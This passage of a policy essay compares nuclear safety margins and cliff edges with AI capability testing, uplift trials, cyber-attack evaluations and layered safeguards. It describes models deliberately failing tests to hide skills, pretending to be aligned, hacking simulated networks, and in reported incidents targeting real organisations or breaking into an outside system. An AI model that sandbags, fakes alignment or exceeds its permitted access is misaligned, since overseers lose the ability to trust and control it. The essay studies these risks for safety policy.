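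### From temperatures to failed attempts

The same arithmetic applies to an AI test in which each attempt either succeeds or fails. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent and *n* at 59, this is again just under 0.05. Fifty-nine failures in a row support, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate below 5 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent requires 299 failures in a row. If one attempt succeeds, the testers need 93 attempts in total to support the 5 per cent bound.

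| Bound on the success rate | Attempts needed, all failures | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99% |
| 2% | 149 | 87% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

The last column shows that a low success rate per attempt may give little protection against a persistent user. A user who can recognise a correct answer needs only one, and a model that has failed 299 times in a row could still produce one within an afternoon.

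The attempts also have to be independent and typical of real use. Fifty-nine attempts at one task with one set of instructions mostly show how the model performs on that task with those instructions. If the model fails each time because the testers forgot to give it a tool it needed, the fifty-nine failures are in effect one observation.

The formula does not hold if the model underperforms on purpose. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a model with the skill would normally succeed in 10 per cent of attempts. The tester also allows a 5 per cent chance that a skilled model would deliberately fail every test. After 59 failures, the probability that the model has the skill falls to about 4.9 per cent. After 5,900 failures, it is still about 4.8 per cent. Almost all of the remaining probability comes from deliberate failure, which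 more attempts of the same kind cannot rule out.

Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. For instance, the company's August risk report relied partly on tests of how well a model can choose when to misbehave, and a model that was good at this could have deliberately failed them.

Better methods of use cause a different problem, because even honest attempts by testers may not represent what people do six months later. Users share prompts, and other companies build software that lets a model plan, search and check its own work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that such additions can make a system more capable than the bare model and can enable help that the bare model would refuse to give. A bound calculated from 299 attempts with last spring's methods does not cover these improvements.

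### Pushing a model towards its limit

Testers who want an upper bound try to find the capabilities that future users might draw out of the model. They use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and switch off the filters around it. They give it tools, long working times and many attempts, and score it on its best attempt. They may also fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of the dangerous task. Fine-tuning can reveal skills that ordinary prompting misses, and it makes deliberate failure harder to sustain because the training rewards success.

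These steps resemble the assumptions in Appendix K. Engineers could confirm by experiment that those physical assumptions erred on the safe side, but testers often can't be sure which way theirs err. For instance, if the training that stops a model from refusing also damages its skill in biology, tests of the "unguarded" version will understate what a user could get from the original.

A buffer is meant to cover whatever the testers miss. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with how efficiently the developer uses it. The buffer was intended to trigger a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. At the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's later example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and at twice that pace of progress it would last about five.

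In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the six-fold figure for the buffer and a guideline to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. Testers instead had to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. Anthropic said that specific methods could go out of date and that the science of testing was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

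The explanation is honest, but it doesn't justify having no number. Not knowing how much margin is enough is normally a reason to keep a generous one. The NRC faced a similar problem in 1988, when companies complained about having to promptly report any error that changed the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F. The agency conceded in the Federal Register that its justification for the figure was "largely judgmental", but kept it. It also required companies to add the sizes of errors in opposite directions instead of letting them cancel out, because two large errors cast doubt on the whole calculation even if the final temperature hardly changes. Anthropic could likewise have kept a rough buffer based on judgment and revised it as the science improved.

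### Novices in a real laboratory

Best estimates of what a model adds to human ability come mainly from trials with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The first group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 people had only the internet.

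For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

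| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards to results from all the tasks. It gives about an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' trust in their models fell over the weeks.

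So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence about small or moderate effects. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its intervals narrowly exclude a tripling of the success rate, the capability threshold in the earlier example with five groups of attackers. They are far from excluding an increase of a fifth, the threshold with fifty groups.

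The trial also tested 2025's models with people who were still learning to use them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded.

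Wrong advice from the models was part of the reason, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested any materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task. That figure is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, as models improve, a best estimate can become an underestimate within a year.

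### Newer trials and different tasks

Results depend heavily on what participants have to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of biology problems solved at a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. About half the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from the biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with the cell task.

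*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial from Amazon, which tested planning instead of laboratory work. Non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the internet alone and another used a model. A third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

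Gupta and colleagues set the criteria for a "material" increase in ability beforehand. Some of the AI-assisted plans had instructions rated equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material increase in only one of the four fields, radiological weapons. A company that looked only at the quality of the instructions would have seen a warning in all four.

Even a well-measured increase in ability is not an estimate of risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the Hong trial. Their median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists overestimated the most. After learning the result, those who answered a second survey lowered their median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak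 in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The respondents thought that if a later trial found a five-fold gain from AI, the probability would rise to only 0.7 per cent, slightly more than double the original 0.3, since an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive.

### When the bound and the estimate disagree

Testers will often find that a model looks dangerous when it is given every advantage, while ordinary users get little from it. Both findings can be correct, and they are relevant to different decisions.

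A developer needs a worst-case bound to argue that a model is safe because it can't do a harmful task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out an argument of this type for cyberattacks. A finding that most people fail to get the model to do the harmful task would not support such an argument, because one skilled user who succeeds may be enough. The bound matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies if users later find a better way to draw out the capability.

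If the worst-case bound on a model's capability is high, the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, and a regulator needs best estimates. Comparing the model with a risk limit requires an estimate of its risk, and choosing between stricter filters and better screening of DNA orders requires an estimate of how much each would change that risk. Combining worst-case assumptions can't provide these estimates.

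The Hong trial, which a METR staff member helped lead, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. METR (2026) therefore proposes testing every model with quick benchmarks and running large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks mean. If a trial gave worrying results, the developer could tighten its safeguards. METR accepts that this works only when a release is reversible and a few months of extra risk are tolerable. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

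Excessive caution also does harm. The NRC found that Appendix K was restricting some reactors unnecessarily and making their electricity more expensive. In *Final Rule*, Travers (2000) asked the commissioners to relax the requirement to assume 102 per cent power, so that some plants could increase their output by a small but worthwhile amount. An inflated bound on an AI model's capabilities leads to filters that turn away more scientists doing legitimate work. It can also make every new model look equally dangerous, so the test no longer helps a company decide where to direct its limited safety effort.

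### Checking that a bound is really a bound

A result can be labelled pessimistic without being an upper bound on what the model can do. Readers of Anthropic's early results, for example, could not have known that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The simplest check is to double the testers' time, tools and number of attempts. If the scores keep rising, the testers have not reached the limit. Flat scores are more reassuring, though an unfamiliar method could still raise them.

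Developers could also publish each bound before release and record whether anyone later beats it with the same model. This would test the method of setting bounds as well as each individual bound. By the earlier formula, if 59 independent bounds all held, developers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the method's bounds hold at least 95 per cent of the time. A company that published ten bounds a year would need about six years to reach 59, and would probably change its methods several times in that period.

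Deliberate underperformance needs a different check, because a model might hide an ability from users as well as testers. Developers could train copies of a model to hide a harmless skill whenever they appear to be under test, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask a separate team to find the skill. If the team missed it in several copies, then failing to find a dangerous skill in a real model would be weak evidence that the model lacked one. Finding it every time would give developers more reason to trust their tests, although a model that learned during ordinary training to hide an ability might do so more subtly than one that engineers had taught.

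## Cliff edges and events beyond the design basis

When a safety bound is too low, the harm depends on what happens just beyond it. Some systems perform slightly worse when conditions exceed their limits, while others fail almost completely. On 11 March 2011, Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, withstood an earthquake stronger than its designers had assumed. It then lost nearly all its electricity to a tsunami about five times as high as the one in its original design.

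### The estimates before the wave

Fukushima Daiichi's designers took their tsunami height from a nearby port, where the sea rose 3.1 metres after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), they had no tsunami records for the site itself, and took the lack of data on nearby tsunami sources as support for the figure. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes of about that size had struck Chile and Alaska in similar geological settings.

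The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later made higher estimates.

| Estimate | Height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m | Tsunami from Chile, 1960 | Built the plant to this height |
| Trial calculation, 2008 | About 15 m | Magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | Asked for a review of the method |
| Reassessment, 2009 | 6.1 m | Standard method with new seabed and tide data | Raised the motors of some cooling pumps |

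The standard method assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami. The trial calculation, made without that assumption, predicted a wave high enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator thought the question needed more study, and a society of civil engineers was still reviewing it in March 2011. TEPCO took no precautions in the meantime, and the regulator did not demand any.

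The earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines, but the emergency generators started and the safety systems worked as designed. Less than an hour later the tsunami, about 15 metres high, flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4, which was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO had not put the key electrical equipment in watertight rooms or high enough to stay dry. The flood stopped almost all the generators, cut off most of the battery power for instruments and valves, and wrecked the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea.

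Unit 1's core was badly damaged within about five hours. Unit 2's steam-driven pump, designed to run for at least four hours, ran for about 68 hours without battery power. But the operators could not lower the reactor's pressure in time to pump in water by other means, and that core melted too, as did Unit 3's. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Units 5 and 6, which stood on slightly higher ground and were already shut down for maintenance, avoided this. One generator at Unit 6, cooled by air instead of seawater, kept running and eventually supplied both units.

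### How a few metres made the difference

The IAEA's safety glossary defines a cliff-edge effect as severely abnormal plant behaviour caused by "an abrupt transition from one plant status to another" after a small deviation in one parameter. A 9-metre wave at Fukushima would probably have wrecked the seawater pumps but left the main buildings dry and some generators running. A wave a few metres higher could flood the generators and switchboards of several reactors at once.

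An ordinary design-basis analysis doesn't reveal such a cliff. A plant that can survive a 6.1-metre wave passes a 6.1-metre test, whether it would fail at 7 metres or at 20. The shaking at Fukushima also exceeded the design values, but the IAEA found no sign that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment, because the designers had left generous margins against earthquakes, though nothing comparable against flooding.

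### Which method failed?

Supporters of probabilistic methods can blame the design basis, because engineers excluded the largest earthquakes as not credible and then treated the plant as safe from them. Supporters of deterministic rules can reply that analysts would have estimated any probability from the same short historical record, which contained no such earthquake off Fukushima. They can add that margins, a deterministic tool, protected the plant from the shaking.

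An IAEA mission to Japan in 2011 concluded that the Fukushima plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. The agency's later report said that the plant's deterministic and probabilistic analyses had failed to identify its vulnerability to flooding. The probabilistic studies had left out floods that start inside the plant and had been optimistic about how well people would manage an accident. Business Standard's *Japan under-estimated Fukushima tsunami risk* reports that the IAEA said the plant had weaknesses that a probabilistic assessment had not fully evaluated. These findings are stronger evidence against the way Japan used PRA than against a thorough PRA, which nobody had carried out.

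The 2008 calculation makes it harder to blame either the deterministic or the probabilistic method alone. It was deterministic, since it assumed an earthquake and worked out the resulting wave. The assumed earthquake, of magnitude 8.3, would have released only about a tenth of the energy of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that occurred, yet the calculated wave height was nearly right. TEPCO had a good estimate, but no rule required it to act while experts disagreed about the method.

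A rough probability could have helped with that decision. Suppose experts had given the new earthquake model only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and had expected a 15-metre wave once in 1,000 years if it was. The chance of such a wave would then have been at least 1 in 10,000 a year, and 1 in 10,000 is the NRC staff's benchmark maximum for core damage from all causes combined. These numbers are invented, but they show that TEPCO didn't have to settle the scientific dispute before fitting watertight doors or moving a generator uphill.

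### Asking how far past the limit a plant survives

European regulators responded with stress tests in 17 countries in 2011 and 2012. They told operators to assume that successive lines of defence failed, however improbable that was. Operators raised the assumed severity of a flood or earthquake until the fuel would be damaged, and reported the level at which each cliff edge appeared. They also assumed the loss of outside power, then of the backup generators, then of the normal supply of cooling water, and calculated how many hours remained before the fuel overheated.

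National regulators reviewed the operators' reports, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' conclusions. The tests had no pass mark and were meant to show how far each plant's design basis was from its nearest cliff edge, and which improvements would increase that distance.

New international standards also made the division between events inside and outside the design basis less sharp. The IAEA now requires designers to consider "design extension conditions", which are accidents that exceed the design basis but that the plant must still keep under control. Engineers may analyse them with realistic calculations instead of stacked pessimistic assumptions. Equipment that is the last protection against a large release must also have some margin for natural hazards worse than the design basis. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External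 Hazards* (2024) traces these requirements to the Fukushima accident, and lists margins against cliff edges and independence between levels of defence among its lessons.

The United States put more emphasis on portable equipment. A 2019 rule, section 50.155 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each plant to have a plan for cooling its fuel if a natural disaster cuts off all its alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water. The plan starts from the lost functions, so it does not depend on predicting the particular disaster. Operators keep portable pumps and generators on site, and the industry stores more at two national centres.

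But this rule requires operators to give the portable equipment reasonable protection only against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's original design basis. Two of the five commissioners objected because newer studies had found that some sites could face worse floods. The NRC dealt with those findings plant by plant. A flood well above the design basis could therefore still disable the equipment meant for such a flood, unless the operator had chosen to store it somewhere safer.

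### From no successes to all successes

AI developers face a cliff edge if a small improvement in a model, or in how people use it, makes a much worse harm possible. The clearest recent candidate is a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route that the builders had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's design had gone through a security review.

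*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs support a true success rate above 78 per cent under these conditions, with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for failed attempts. Both Astra models also devised and tested their own lines of attack and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

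The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold, though they still had no passwords.

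The models might also have done better with internet access, which they lacked, or on a larger network, which would have offered more ways in. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it lacked the ability.

Some of the jump comes from how AISI scored the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the older model with the first Astra on graded sets of problems. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy problems, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. These are large improvements, but the success rate did not go from zero to 100 per cent on any set.

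In a long attack, gradual improvement in a model's success rate at each step produces an abrupt rise in its chance of completing the whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps, each dependent on the one before, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step this rises to 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent to 72 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because a real model can retry a failed step.

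A full attack on AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, took 32 steps. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Someone counting only finished attacks would have seen no progress before Mythos Preview, but the average number of steps gave some warning.

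The cliff is still real. The water at Fukushima also rose continuously, but the damage jumped when it reached the electrical equipment. A company loses much less when a model almost breaks into its network than when the model copies its files. Developers need the graded score to see how close a model is to the edge, and the all-or-nothing score to judge what would happen beyond it.

Safeguards can have cliff edges too. A filter may stop nearly every attempt at misuse for months, then stop very few after someone publishes a phrasing that defeats it. This change would not show up in the model's capability score, because the model itself has not changed.

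### Steps that nobody can undo

A mistaken threshold can do more harm if the developer can no longer withdraw the model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, staff can shut off access, but nobody can recall published or stolen weights. After a theft, the developer may not know that a copy exists.

Suppose a developer underestimates the danger of a hosted model and takes ten days to discover the mistake and withdraw the model. If the developer had published the weights instead, and the model stayed useful to attackers for two years, the danger would last 73 times as long. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering a hosted service, even if its tests of the two models give identical results.

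The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones also gives a rough date for when a danger that starts in closed models could spread. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and it later measured smaller gaps. If a six-month lag held, attackers could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about May 2027. AISI warned that its measurements might not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps, so defenders could have more or less time than this.

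Attackers already use such models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes their lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also said the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. The rise is evidence that people misuse models that nobody can recall, but it doesn't show that those models have reached the level of the Zero Energy results.

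### If a threshold is wrong or passes unnoticed

TEPCO's worst omission was doing nothing while experts reviewed the higher estimate. AI companies have sometimes done better. Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it expanded its tests of the safeguards and security controls without waiting for a firm answer. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

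That precaution works only when somebody suspects a model is near a threshold. If nobody does, the developer or a government has to rely on emergency measures. AISI had to do so in 2026, after the hacking test in which Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Out-Law reports that staff stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems, and later that day shut off all access to the tested models and briefed the NCSC.

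Staff responded quickly once they knew, but the hour does not include the time before discovery. In another case, Anthropic took from January to August to find that a model had broken into an outside system. An emergency plan that starts with an alert gives no protection during those months.

Governments can also prepare the likely victims. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the day they came out with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in AI models changes the risk for all organisations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could shorten the time between one organisation's discovery and everyone else's response, though neither stops a dangerous model.

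A developer can also slow down before anything goes wrong. On 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. His main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

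This was separate from Anthropic's pause on general releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the filters against misuse did not meet the standard needed for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring. A pause on release protects the public from misuse of a finished model, but only the other two measures reduce the danger of an unreleased model that escapes control or is stolen.

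Whether six weeks is long enough depends on the problem. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that very low risk would require many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. In the group's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

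These judgements are about different things. Six weeks may be enough to repair a known weakness in a data centre's security, even if it hardly changes when the industry reaches a dangerous ability. The delay is the kind of interim precaution that TEPCO failed to take. But Anthropic decided for itself how long the delay should last and what would count as enough progress, although Amodei said it could continue past January.

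Amodei wants a law to cover such decisions. According to CyberScoop, he would rather stop companies from training and releasing new models that lack matching safeguards than limit the computing power they use for research. A federal centre could decide when to order a pause. If the centre saw worrying results as soon as the company did, such a law would fill the kind of gap that existed at Fukushima, where the regulator knew about the higher estimate but did not require TEPCO to act promptly.

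### A stress test for AI models

A regulator could get much of the missing information from the European method. Testers would start from the conditions that the developer's safeguards are meant to withstand and make those conditions steadily worse until serious harm became possible.

| Question for a nuclear plant | Question for an AI developer | What testers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| How high can the water rise before fuel is damaged? | How much time, skill and money can attackers have beyond what the developer assumed? | Successful attacks at each level of effort |
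| What happens if outside power fails, then the generators? | What happens if the filters fail, then the monitoring? | Dangerous help that still reaches the attacker |
| How many hours remain before the fuel overheats? | How soon could serious harm follow, and how soon could staff stop the model? | Time to detect, decide and shut down, in unannounced drills |
| What can operators do once the core has melted? | What can anyone do once the weights are public? | Time to repair vulnerable software or tighten checks on DNA orders |

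A hypothetical example shows what the first row could add. Two developers design their safeguards to withstand 100 hours of attack, and testers get no dangerous answers from either in that time. With 200 hours, testers get one answer past the first developer's filters, and with 400 hours they get three. They get none past the second developer's filters in 200 hours, but after 250 hours they find a method that works on almost every question. Both developers pass the 100-hour test, but the second has a cliff edge. It could prepare a replacement filter or limit how many questions an account can ask before a person reviews the account.

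The third row requires comparing the time an attacker needs with the time the developer needs to detect and stop the attack. If a developer needs 12 hours to notice an attack and another 6 to approve a shutdown, an attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would finish before the shutdown was approved. To interrupt the fastest run, the developer would have to do both in little more than five hours, which is about how long operators at Unit 1 had before serious core damage. A well-defended network would probably slow the attacker, so testers would need to repeat the measurement with defenders present.

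The developer could do the first assessment, as plant operators did, with a body like AISI reviewing it and institutes from other countries checking that review. An AI stress test covers only one model and one set of attack methods, so its results would go out of date sooner than those for a reactor, which changes little between inspections. Developers would have to repeat the test for each important model. They could also give the current model extra training or better tools to see what a slightly more capable one might do.

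The regulator would also have to decide beforehand what a developer must do while it disputes a bad result. It might require the developer to keep the weights private and restrict risky uses until reviewers settled the dispute, and set a deadline for the review. Such a rule would sometimes delay a model that later proved harmless. But if the developer could wait for agreement before acting, the test might do no more good than TEPCO's estimate of a 15-metre tsunami.

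## Do layers of AI safeguards fail independently?

Switching off one AI safeguard at a time shows whether the others are enough without it, but several may fail together, and defence in depth then protects much less than it seems to. In the earlier two-pump example, both pumps fail once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about once in 900 demands.

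### The beta factor

That figure comes from the beta-factor model, one of several methods for common-cause failures in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that also disable every similar component. If one pump fails with total probability *Q*, the independent part is (1 − β)*Q* and the shared part is β*Q*. Both pumps fail if each has its own independent failure or if the shared cause occurs:

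P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With *Q* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or 1 in 925. The shared cause accounts for more than 90 per cent of that. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the probability of losing all three would still be about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if the failures were independent.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. Most nuclear risk assessments now use more detailed models that also cover partial failures, such as the loss of two pumps out of three. All these models depend on analysts recognising what the components have in common, such as design, maintenance or surroundings. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, a motor-driven pump and a steam-driven pump both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The NRC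 also cautions that components from different manufacturers may share the same design.

### One flame at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks. According to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, the flame ignited a temporary foam seal around some cables, and the fire spread to the cables.

The cables ran through a room directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, the fire began at about 12:20, and some 20 minutes later the controls and instruments for Unit 1's emergency cooling started to behave oddly. The operator shut down the reactor at 12:51, and three minutes later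 the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems.

The plant had two divisions of safety equipment so that one could replace the other, but the fire damaged circuits in both. Nuclear Engineering International reports that operators lowered the reactor's pressure and improvised a way to cool the core with a pump from the plant's ordinary water system.

An industry standard on the independence of safety circuits had come out the year before the fire. The NRC issued new guidelines in 1976 and detailed fire regulations in 1980. A fault tree that covered only pumps, valves and motors would have missed the danger, because the two divisions shared a cable route. The flood at Fukushima later exposed a similar weakness when it reached generators and switchboards that all stood too low.

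### What AI safeguards have in common

AI developers also describe their safeguards as layers. The table lists the common layers and what each can have in common with the others, though details differ between companies.

| Layer | What it can share with other layers |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | A base model, and examples of dangerous requests, with the filters |
| Filters on questions and answers | A model, a dataset or a supplier with the monitoring |
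| Monitoring of use | The same, plus the developer's list of dangers |
| Limits on who has access | The assumption that dangerous users look different from legitimate ones |
| Security of the weights | Staff and computer systems with filters, monitoring and access limits |
| Outside response, such as screening DNA orders | Little technology, but often the assumption that the developer will notice trouble and report it |

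Theft of the weights is the closest counterpart to the candle that started the Browns Ferry fire, because it defeats the filters, the monitoring and the access limits all at once. A danger the developer failed to list can have a similar effect, because the model won't have been trained to refuse requests involving it, and the filters and monitoring won't have been set to look for it.

Safeguards can also fail together when AI models are used to check other AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. Better models may therefore be less independent checks on each other. Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google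 DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training data is one possible reason.

People's errors are also correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

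### Training methods with the same weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether alignment techniques, which are meant to stop a model from causing harm, would fail under the same conditions. Their example is a set of ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion times. If the techniques always failed together, they would all fail 1 time in 10, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

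They then compared seven techniques with seven general conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One uses human ratings of the model's answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could defeat all three:

- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
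- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model applies what it learned in alignment training in dangerous ways when it meets new situations.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering identifies and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. A deceptive model might defeat representation engineering, but the technique does not depend on a judge, and two models could not defeat it by colluding. Both techniques could still fail under the last condition on the list. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained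 with debate.

This analysis is useful for choosing what to research, but it can't supply a value for β. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it rests on judgement instead of experiments. Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't measure how likely they are. Two techniques that share one likely weakness may fail together more often than two that share five improbable ones. The study covers only the first layer in the table, and Dung and Mai suggest that monitoring and other controls could add a different kind of protection.

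### Measurements from 2026

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that people recommend layers of AI security without saying how much protection each layer adds. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tried to find out.

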